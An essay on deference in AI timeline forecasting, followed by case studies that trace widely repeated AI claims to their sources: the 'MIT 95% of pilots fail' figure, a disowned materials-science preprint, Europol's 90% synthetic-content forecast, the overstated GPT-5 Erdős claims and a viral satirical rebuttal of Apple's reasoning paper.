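People who work on AI risk call their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive *timelines*. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who state timelines have formed an independent impression. Clarke thought the rest might be treating each other's views as independent when they all derive from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Ten was only an example, and Clarke had no data yet.

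Clarke feared that this correlation neglect would make people too sure of their dates, which could lead the whole field to believe it had more or less settled the question. Groups of people who mostly talk to each other could converge on a date for no good reason. People who never say whom they follow also have little reason to check whether they chose well.

One reader replied with an example from 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI was about to pass some threshold, which the reader had since forgotten. They believed it because smart people they trusted did. The reader asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others like themselves and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. The dozen people did well to believe him, but their agreement added little evidence beyond what he had said.

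### What 91 forum users answered

Clarke's post ended by inviting readers to take a survey. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the answers of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related site for discussing reasoning and AI. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, they named whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most.

Respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, and each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Cotra had written a long report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving first choices three points, second choices two and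 third choices one barely changed the results.

The five most popular names may not represent five separate opinions. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, which leaves about three lines of thinking among the five.

The number of people who named themselves is evidence against Clarke's suspicion that few people think independently, but it may overstate how many do. Respondents decided for themselves how much thought counts as an independent view, and people like to believe they have one. One respondent later admitted that they had probably claimed an independent view even though they had largely picked up their beliefs from the people around them.

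Anyone could answer the survey, and the invitation came at the end of a post about careless deference, so the 91 respondents may differ from other forum users in ways that the margin of error for a random sample (about 10 percentage points for a share near 50%) doesn't cover. The survey shows that some people who follow this debate closely rely on the same few forecasters, but not how common this is among AI researchers or policy staff, or whom they follow today. Clarke also didn't ask how much weight respondents gave each name or why they chose it, so the results don't distinguish people convinced by Cotra's arguments from people who had only heard that she was the expert.

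### Stating two views separately

Clarke proposes that people say where their dates come from. For example, someone could explain that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, or that they follow Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most.

Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, suggests keeping track of both an independent impression and an *all-things-considered view*, which also takes into account what other people believe and how trustworthy they seem. Aird tries to say which one he is reporting, and uses the all-things-considered view to make decisions.

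Suppose Nadia's own analysis gives a 40% chance that AI will automate most research by 2030. Her colleagues say 10%, so she settles on the average, 25%. If she publishes only the 25%, a reader who averages it with her colleagues' 10% gets 17.5%, which counts the colleagues' opinion twice. If she also publishes her original 40%, the reader can average that with the 10% and get 25%.

An independent impression can include reasons learned from other people, as long as it doesn't rely on the fact that those people hold the belief. This distinction is hard to apply. One of Clarke's readers warned that when somebody gives technical reasons for a forecast date, listeners often think they are weighing the reasons when they are adopting the speaker's opinion. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments.

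The EA Forum entry *Independent impression* describes a stricter 2009 proposal that allowed only evidence people had verified themselves. The economist Robin Hanson liked the idea but pointed out that evidence can be more or less indirect. One person may have just looked a fact up in an encyclopedia, while another vaguely remembers doing so long ago. Under the 2009 proposal, hardly anyone outside an AI company could have an independent impression of its unreleased models.

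Some forecasters try to publish something close to their independent impressions. One, who gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, explained in a forum comment that they did so to avoid "deference cascades". Adjusting for other people's opinions would have made the forecast somewhat later and less certain. The forecaster also found it hard to separate the independent impression from the adjusted view, because both came from talking to many people. Another forum user argued that people should state their own views even if those are less accurate on average, because listeners learn more from them.

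Sharing an independent impression works well among forecasters who will combine the numbers, but a journalist may mistake it for the forecaster's best estimate. The forecaster therefore needs to label it as an independent impression.

Deference doesn't necessarily make people expect AI sooner. A forecaster with short timelines once polled readers for their independent impressions and for their views after deferring to others. The independent impressions put advanced AI noticeably earlier, which the forecaster took as weak evidence that deference had made readers' forecasts later.

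### When deferring is right

Someone who refuses to defer gives up the benefit of combining forecasts. Suppose three people predict that a milestone will arrive in 2028, 2032 and 2042, and it arrives in 2032. Their squared errors are 16, 0 and 100, an average of about 38.7. The average of their predictions is 2034, which has a squared error of only 4. In general,

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

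By this measure, the average forecast's error is never larger than the forecasters' average error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. The best individual forecast, here 2032, can still be more accurate, but nobody knows in advance which one that will be. If the other two people had copied the one who said 2042, the variance would be zero and averaging would not reduce the error.

Accuracy also depends on whose forecasts are averaged. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below them.

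Averaging forecasts can't remove an error they all share, and recent AI forecasts mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, whose 2025 article many readers had dismissed as company hype. Mostly, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who had deferred to them, while allowing for some delay, would have done better than someone who trusted the superforecasters, even though the leaders had an obvious interest in exaggerating.

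People argued at length about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, who had done as much as anyone to develop the case that AI could kill everybody and by 2022 considered this nearly certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, agreed that newcomers should take experts' views into account. But he argued that they shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

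Garfinkel's evidence was a series of overconfident predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said a full review would look better for Yudkowsky.

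A researcher objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that other people's records look cleaner mainly because they never made big claims. The researcher also thought deference was most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky deserved more of it than almost anyone. Garfinkel replied that an innovative thinker doesn't necessarily give reliable probabilities, and that people who already took AI risk seriously still needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%. He later conceded that he hadn't supported his main conclusion well enough, because he had never properly weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his experience. Garfinkel's distinction between innovative thinking and reliable probabilities still seems right for anyone who needs an estimate of the risk.

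The critic also pointed out that forecasters who report all-things-considered views will tend to have better records than those who report their own views, so people who judge forecasters by their records will end up deferring to forecasters who themselves defer to others. Scoring the two kinds of view separately would avoid punishing forecasters who follow Aird's advice.

A forecaster's good record on one subject may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that the technical predictions had held up, while those about politics and culture mostly hadn't. It could therefore make sense to rely on Kokotajlo's forecasts of how capable models will become, but not of how governments will react.

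### Whether forecasts move together

The best recent data on AI forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the early forecasts and the 1.7 million words of reasons panelists gave for them. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

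For example, if two experts' best guesses are 2035 and 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years, the variance within each forecast is 25, and so is the variance between the best guesses. If one expert had copied the other, the variance between their best guesses would be zero. The panel's disagreement is therefore evidence against everyone following one leader, though two camps that each followed their own leader would produce much the same pattern. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads, so the experts weren't simply adopting those views.

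One LEAP question asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. This measured what panelists expected their colleagues to believe, which can differ from what they believed themselves, so the answers can't be used as their own forecasts of progress. For example, a panelist who was certain that progress would fall on the border between slow and moderate could have predicted an even split between the two. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected this after readers objected.

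Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, have changed their forecasts together more visibly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They shared a forecasting model, which originally relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had also started using company revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, because METR's measurements had serious weaknesses for this purpose.

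Their November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters said the biggest reason for the revision was METR's estimate, published in a report five days earlier, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

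Outsiders can't fully check that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. People who revised their forecasts were therefore partly deferring to METR. By Goldman's test, METR's conclusion still adds some evidence beyond Anthropic's own statements, because METR could have found that progress was slower. Agreement among several forecasters who all read the report adds much less.

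*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter published on 18 November, described many people rethinking their timelines in response to the report. Mowshowitz complained that they should have made many of these changes months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress, and worried that some were now overreacting. He had read both the report and the AI Futures forecast but did not fully adopt the forecast, putting the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

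### Telling shared evidence from imitation

Forecasters who change their dates in the week after a major report may each be responding to the report itself, or some may be copying a well-known forecaster who changed dates that week. Their stated reasons don't show which happened, because someone who copied Kokotajlo's date could also copy his reason and sincerely say that the METR report convinced them.

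An experiment could separate the two causes. One of Clarke's readers proposed asking people for a probability, showing them somebody else's, and asking again. The other person could be an expert, a professor in a different field or a layperson. If everyone saw the same number, any difference in how much they changed their answers would show the effect of who gave it.

For the November revisions, researchers could have randomly divided a panel into three groups. The first would read only METR's report. The second would also read the AI Futures Project's reasoning, with the forecasters' names and final dates removed, and the third would read both documents in full. Suppose the average probability of an AI that can replace human researchers in 2027 rose from 20% to 30% in the first group, to 36% in the second and to 45% in the third. The six extra points in the second group would come from the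 reasoning. The further nine in the third would come from knowing who the forecasters were and what they had concluded, and would measure deference, though some of it could be justified if the forecasters had good records.

Without an experiment, a panel could ask members for their independent impressions and their all-things-considered views, along with the dates on which they read the report and first saw someone else's revision. If members who had seen only other people's revisions moved as far as those who had read the report, deference would be the more likely explanation. This evidence would be weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment, because people who follow famous forecasters closely may differ from the rest in other ways. LEAP already has some of the data collection needed, since it records reasons and has begun to repeat questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's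 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists reconsidered their 2025 forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040.

Garfinkel points to Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", which caused a big reaction although it contained no significant new arguments. He concludes that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people beyond the arguments he gives for them. That is probably right, but Garfinkel cites no survey of readers' probabilities before and after the essay, so some readers may have been upset without changing their minds.

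## Three widely repeated AI findings traced to their sources

It is hard to prove that one forecaster copied another's date. Copying is easier to see with a published statistic, because the articles that repeat it are dated and a mistake in one often reappears in the next. Like a medical case report on one patient harmed by a drug, tracing a statistic can show that copying happens, and perhaps how, but not how often.

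Case reports about AI claims have a further weakness, because people mostly trace claims that already look suspicious. If they traced twenty in a year and found that sixteen had poor support, that wouldn't show that 80% of all AI claims do, because nobody checked the thousands of others. People also rarely write articles about numbers they traced and found correct, and some errors go unnoticed. The cases in this section and the next two can therefore show how a weak claim gains authority, but not how often AI claims are wrong.

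### "95% of AI pilots fail"

In July 2025, four people connected with NANDA, an MIT project that develops software for networks of AI agents, finished a 26-page report on generative AI in business. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, used interviews with people at 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The famous number comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI:

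| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

A task-specific tool is one that a company builds or buys for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts. According to the chart, 80% of organisations had never piloted one, and 5% had one in successful use. The other 95% includes the 40% of organisations that had never looked into such tools.

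A note under the chart defines a successful tool as one that users or executives said had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix instead requires a tool to have passed the pilot stage and to have measurable targets, with returns measured six months after the pilot. A tool that saved a little time every day might meet the second definition but not the first. A tool that didn't meet either definition could still have produced some return.

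Challapally and colleagues open their summary by saying that 95% of organisations "are getting zero return". Two sentences later, they describe the successful 5% as "integrated AI pilots", and elsewhere as custom tools or enterprises. The failure rate for pilots therefore came from the report itself, not from journalists, although the chart that accompanies it doesn't support it.

The figure began to spread widely on 18 August, when Fortune ran a story headlined "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, had interviewed Challapally but gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, well over twice the real numbers. It is unclear where the wrong numbers came from, but they help trace the story, like the misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury counted, because a writer who repeats them probably got them from Fortune.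 They appeared the next day in OODA Loop's *95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing*, which reproduced Estrada's text, including the words "I spoke with Aditya Challapally".

They appear again in another Fortune article, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025), published on 21 August. Kahn also repeated a second mistake. Challapally and colleagues wrote that tools made with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33% of the time, or about half as often. Estrada and Kahn both wrote that in-house tools succeeded "only one-third as often", which would be about 22%.

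Accounts of what was failing also kept changing. By 25 August it was investments, in Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025). Technology shares fell that week, and Kahn reported that investors were reacting to the MIT report and to a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman about a bubble in AI startups. Kahn thought they were looking for reasons to sell, so the fall is poor evidence of how much the report mattered.

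Critics responded within days. Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, described requesting the report through a form on NANDA's website, receiving nothing, and eventually finding a copy on LinkedIn. After several readings, Werbach still couldn't find any support for "zero return" and called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quoted Werbach and criticized the chart under the heading "Is 5% of 20% Actually 95% of Nothing?"

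People kept repeating the figure despite this. In 2026 Tom Zehren, who runs the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, still thought it worth attacking in the opening speech of a conference. *The 95% Enterprise AI Failure Stat Is Wrong*, an account of the speech, describes the figure as having become accepted truth through presentations and board meetings.

In January 2026 the technology analyst Azeem Azhar published an attempt to trace the number, focusing mostly on what "MIT" meant. He sent questions to the two MIT-based authors, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari, and got no answer. The faculty director of the MIT Media Lab called the document preliminary and said it had been posted briefly to invite comments. In December 2025, four months after people began calling it "the MIT study", MIT's head of media relations told Azhar that MIT investigators had been involved but that it was "unpublished,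 non-peer-reviewed work".

Challapally and colleagues have not replied, so the best defence of the report is in its own caveats. They call the chart "directionally accurate", warn that success meant different things at different organisations, and admit that six months may be too short to see results. Kahn added that other surveys had also found many failures. In one, 88% of AI pilots never reached production, while in another, companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. The gap between those figures mostly shows how much the failure rate depends on what counts as failing.

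The best-known rebuttal came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and takes the prospect of very powerful AI seriously. Wiblin (2026) pointed out that if 20% of organisations piloted a task-specific tool and 5% succeeded, a quarter of those that tried succeeded, which he considered impressive given the models available in 2024. He also noted that all four authors work on AI agents, and that their report recommends agent software, including NANDA's, as the solution to the failures it describes. Kahn had raised the same possible incentive in August, but said there was no sign that NANDA had skewed its results.

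Wiblin is right about the denominator, but the figure of a quarter is also uncertain. If the chart rests on the 52 interviews, as he infers, about ten organisations had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3% to 56% with two successes out of ten, and about 7% to 65% with three. Azhar suggested 10% to 40% after asking several language models, but that range looks too narrow. The percentages in the chart are all multiples of five, so somebody probably rounded them. Two organisations out of 52 would be 4%, and three would be 6%.

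The quarter is also a share of organisations, not of pilots. If ten companies ran five pilots each and three companies had one success each, 30% of the companies would have succeeded, but 94% of the pilots (47 of 50) would have failed. The headline could therefore be roughly true. Wiblin makes a mistake similar to the journalists' when he concludes that a quarter of custom *applications* quickly turn a profit. He also overlooks that a tool could count as a success by raising productivity alone.

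The interview questions that Challapally and colleagues printed at the back of their report include how many pilots each organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many of those were now in use at scale. The answers could have settled this, but the researchers didn't publish them.

The rebuttal also contains errors. The notes to Wiblin's episode say that over 90% of staff used chatbots for work and that this made no headlines. But Fortune (2025) ran a story on this "shadow AI" on 19 August. The report's text refers to workers at over 90% of *companies*, a much weaker claim, although the label on its own chart says 90% of employees.

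Fortune could have checked the figure most easily, on or before 18 August, because Estrada was already talking to the lead author and could have asked what the 95% was a percentage of. Later reporters had trouble getting the report, but they could have found a problem in Estrada's story alone. If bought tools succeed 67% of the time and in-house tools a third as often, the overall success rate must be between 22% and 67%, so it can't be 5%.

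### The preprint about a materials laboratory

Checking the source would have helped readers much less with "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", a preprint that Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted in November 2024. It described an American company with more than 1,000 researchers that had given some of its teams an AI tool for inventing materials. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the preprint claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and came up with 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

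A reader who followed a citation back to the preprint would have found those numbers, with statistics to support them. An audit like Puy and colleagues' study of irrigation claims would have counted the preprint as a document with original data. The problem was in the data themselves, which outsiders couldn't see.

The paper also had unusually strong backing for a student's work. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it, and Acemoglu had just won a Nobel prize. The Economist, the Wall Street Journal and Nature's news pages covered it. Podcasts repeated the 44%, and 80,000 Hours, which later took apart the 95% figure, used the paper in its case that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two official bodies that cited it as well. Their dates matter, because doubts had already reached MIT:

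| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Toner-Rodgers posts the preprint |
| January 2025 | A computer scientist raises concerns with Acemoglu and Autor |
| Early February | MIT begins a confidential review |
| 27 March | The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, cites the paper |
| 1 April | The European Central Bank cites it |
| 16 May | MIT publicly disowns it |

TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the January query came from somebody with experience in materials science. Acemoglu and Autor took the concerns to MIT. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT had asked the preprint site to mark the paper as withdrawn because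 Toner-Rodgers, who was no longer at the university, hadn't done so himself.

Privacy law prevents MIT from revealing what its review found. MIT disowned the paper, but nobody has publicly shown whether the experiment took place in some form or how the numbers were produced. The episode also doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists. Readers who raised their estimate of AI's usefulness because of this paper should return to their earlier estimate, not a lower one.

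The staff who wrote for Congress and the central bank couldn't have known about a confidential review. For more than three months, the people with the best reason to distrust the paper didn't say so publicly, so everyone else could see only the praise. There is a case for this secrecy, since it protects a student who has done nothing wrong from a public accusation. But MIT could perhaps have announced that it was looking into the paper's data without giving a view on the result. Acemoglu and Autor said they eventually spoke out because the unpublished paper was influencing projections of what AI would do for science.

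After MIT's statement, scientists listed oddities that had been there from the start. A study on this scale would need close cooperation from one of a few very large companies, yet its only author was a second-year student, and the experiment had supposedly begun before he started his doctorate. The tool also seemed to work across very different kinds of material, which would surprise a specialist, and nearly every measure of success showed a clear, statistically significant effect.

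Much of this is clear only in hindsight. Economists do get confidential data from companies they can't name, and some students get lucky. One computational materials physicist who read the paper believed it at first. Suppose one in 51 papers like this has untrustworthy data, or odds of 1 to 50, and this set of oddities is five times as common in those papers as in sound ones. The odds then rise to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. With those invented numbers, a reader would have had good reason to call someone and check, but not to make an accusation.

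It is hard to tell from citation counts whether people still rely on the paper, because people who discuss the scandal also cite it. Documents written before May 2025 also remain in circulation, and a reader who finds the 44% figure in one won't learn that MIT disowned it unless they look further or the publisher has added a note.

Few people were in a position to make the simplest check. Before praising the paper, Acemoglu or Autor could have asked to speak to someone at the company, or to see the agreement under which it shared its data. Journalists could have asked whether either of them had done this. Without an answer, Acemoglu and Autor's praise was good evidence that the analysis was interesting and well constructed, but weak evidence that the laboratory's records were real. The articles and briefings that followed added almost no evidence that the records were real, because they all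 depended on the same unseen data.

### "90% of online content will be AI-generated by 2026"

The third claim is a forecast, so people could eventually compare it with what happened. In a 2022 report on deepfakes, Europol, the European Union's police agency, wrote that "as much as 90 percent" of what is online "may be synthetically generated by 2026". In that sentence, Europol attributed the forecast to "experts" without naming them or saying whether they had measured anything, built a model or simply guessed. It also isn't clear whether there were several experts or one whom others had quoted.

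The sentence contains two hedges, "as much as" and "may". Harrison quoted it correctly in *Experts*, a story for the technology site Futurism, but the headline, "Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026", dropped both and turned a possible upper limit into a prediction. The Living Library, a site that collects governance material for people who work in policy, then published an extract under the same headline.

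The headline also changed what the claim was about. Europol defined synthetic media as media "generated or manipulated using artificial intelligence", which could include a holiday photograph that a phone has sharpened with AI, though few people would call that photograph AI-generated. Harrison's story noted that the report concentrated on disinformation, but Europol had also written that most synthetic media was for gaming or for improving services and quality of life. Someone who saw only the headline could easily imagine an internet that was 90% fake.

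By September 2026, the forecast could be compared with data. Monica Attard made the comparison in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), using measurements by Graphite, a company that helps websites rank higher in search results. Graphite ran AI detectors on 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025, and counted an article as AI-generated if the detectors attributed more than half of it to AI. By this measure, about 52% were AI-generated. When Graphite repeated the exercise in early 2026, with three detectors instead of two, it got 50%. The two-point difference could come from the change of detectors, so it doesn't show that AI writing is in decline.

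Graphite's figure of half is far below 90%, but it covers only articles, while Europol's experts were talking about all online content, including videos, pictures and social media posts. If articles made up a tenth of that content and half of them were synthetic, about 94% of everything else would have to be synthetic for the total to reach 90%. That sounds far too high if "synthetic" means generated entirely by a model, but it is much harder to rule out if the word includes every photograph that software has touched up. The forecast was too vague to score properly, which is a fault, but it looks wrong on the ordinary reading of the headline.

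The share also depends on whether one counts all published articles or those people are likely to see. Graphite found that only 14% of the articles ranking in Google's search results were AI-generated, and 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity brought up in their answers.

Still, it would be unfair to call the forecast pure nonsense. Europol published it in the year ChatGPT came out, when most people had never used a program that could write a passable article. AI now seems to write around half of online articles, so someone who dismissed the forecast then because AI would never produce more than a tiny share of what is online would have been badly wrong about articles.

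The article that checked the forecast also introduced new mistakes. It gives Europol's figure first as 92% and later as 90%. It says "several research companies" confirmed that about 52% of the information on the internet is AI-generated, but the measurements it describes are all Graphite's and cover only articles. Two of its other references are to the news site Axios, and one of those is a report on Graphite's work. A reader who counted the companies, the journalists and the university separately would count one firm's detector results as several independent findings.

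The estimate passed from Europol's 2022 report to Futurism's headline, then to a policy library, and by September 2026 to a university article that got the number wrong. Checking it would have been easiest at the start. Whoever wrote Europol's sentence presumably knew where the estimate came from and could have replaced "experts" with a name in a few seconds. After that, a reporter at Futurism could have emailed Europol to ask who the experts were.

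## Capability claims misread from posts, papers and graphs

A reporter would have had to email Europol to learn where its forecast came from. In October 2025, a message to one mathematician in Manchester would have prevented a claim about OpenAI's GPT-5. The claim exaggerated what AI could do, and some people who saw it disproved then underestimated AI just as badly. The cases here, like the statistics above, can't show how often such errors happen.

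### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in more than a thousand papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website, erdosproblems.com, which marks each problem as open or solved. On 17 October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and claimed partial results for another 11. According to Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, 100,000 people viewed a similar post by the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck.

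Two terms in these posts are ambiguous. Mathematicians normally call a problem "open" if nobody has solved it, but on Bloom's site the word means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. "Finding" a solution can mean working it out or looking it up, and GPT-5 had looked these up in published papers that Bloom had missed. So it was true that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems listed as open, but Weil's description of them as "previously unsolved" was false because the solutions had already been published.

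Bloom objected almost immediately. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, quotes him as calling the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", while The Decoder quotes him as calling it "a dramatic misinterpretation", so at least one of them misquoted him. Weil deleted his post, and Bubeck deleted his the next day, saying people had misunderstood him.

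On 11 October, six days before the Friday posts, Bubeck had described the same kind of result accurately, writing that GPT-5 had solved a problem by realising that it "had actually been solved 20 years ago". He later said he had been excited about how well such tools can search the literature. Marcus didn't believe that Bubeck had merely been misunderstood. The 11 October post shows that Bubeck knew what the model had done, which makes his later wording careless at best.

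The episode was good evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, which the mathematician Terence Tao considered the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. It gave almost no evidence about whether AI could prove anything new, because GPT-5 would have found the same papers either way. But readers could easily take it as a sign that AI couldn't. Landymore wrote that ChatGPT seemed only to have copied "someone else's homework", and advised scepticism whenever anyone in the industry says that chatbots are making breakthroughs on their own.

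### What AI did with open problems in 2026

The same mistake happened again within ten weeks. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that another user soon pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. A proof-checking program couldn't have caught the mistake, because it checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether the problem has already been solved.

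By 4 January, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini model, run on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open, had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems.

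On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which most mathematicians had believed. The problem concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. OpenAI published the argument with comments from nine leading mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation".

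In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post that also appeared on LessWrong on 2 December, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematics papers mention them. Binder found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, by AI or by people relying heavily on it, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

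| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 |

The five problems in the top row include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the help of internal Claude models. Counting mentions measures how much attention a problem gets, not how hard it is. But the counts are evidence against the complaint that AI solves only problems nobody cares about, which would have been fair for the ten problems in Weil's post.

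Anyone who took the October episode as proof that language models can't do original mathematics turned out to be badly wrong within seven months. They made much the same mistake as the people who believed Weil, because both groups used a literature search to judge a model's ability to prove theorems.

### A joke that people shared as a refutation

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people read as showing that AI can't reason. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy collapsed to almost zero beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 discs take 255 and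 15 take 32,767.

People exaggerated the paper at once. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes a post with 12 million views claiming that Apple had "just proved" that such models "don't actually reason at all". The work seemed fine to Mowshowitz if people described it accurately.

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply, attributed the collapse to the design of the experiments. Alex Lawsen had the idea, ran some quick tests and noticed the reply's best point, but Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing. Lawsen had meant it as a joke, and called it "obvious satire" in an essay quoted in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025). He realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about that quality. The Decoder reported that he also told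 readers going viral had been "kind of scary".

Few of the people sharing it knew this. On 16 June the technology site Fudzilla (2025) presented the reply as a serious demolition of Apple's work by "a top boffin", though Kellogg describes Lawsen as a non-researcher. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that people were still sharing it as a real refutation after Lawsen had explained himself. Reading the paper might not have helped them, because although the acknowledgements include a joke about Claude's trouble with quotation marks, even the corrected version is written as a serious argument.

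Its worst error concerned output limits. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can produce only a limited number per answer. The first version assumed that a model had to rewrite the whole list of moves so far at every step. At 10 tokens per move, 8 discs would take 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 255), or 326,400 tokens, far above some models' limit of 64,000. But the models wrote the list only once, which takes about 2,550 tokens. The corrected version counts the list once and finds that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs. Most models had failed before 9, so the limit can't explain the collapse.

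Many readers blamed the errors on Claude, but according to a footnote in the corrected version, Claude's draft had the models writing the list once, and a human who commented on the draft suggested the wrong assumption. The corrected version still contains at least one slip. Its reference for the Apple paper gives the identifying number of a different paper, about the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

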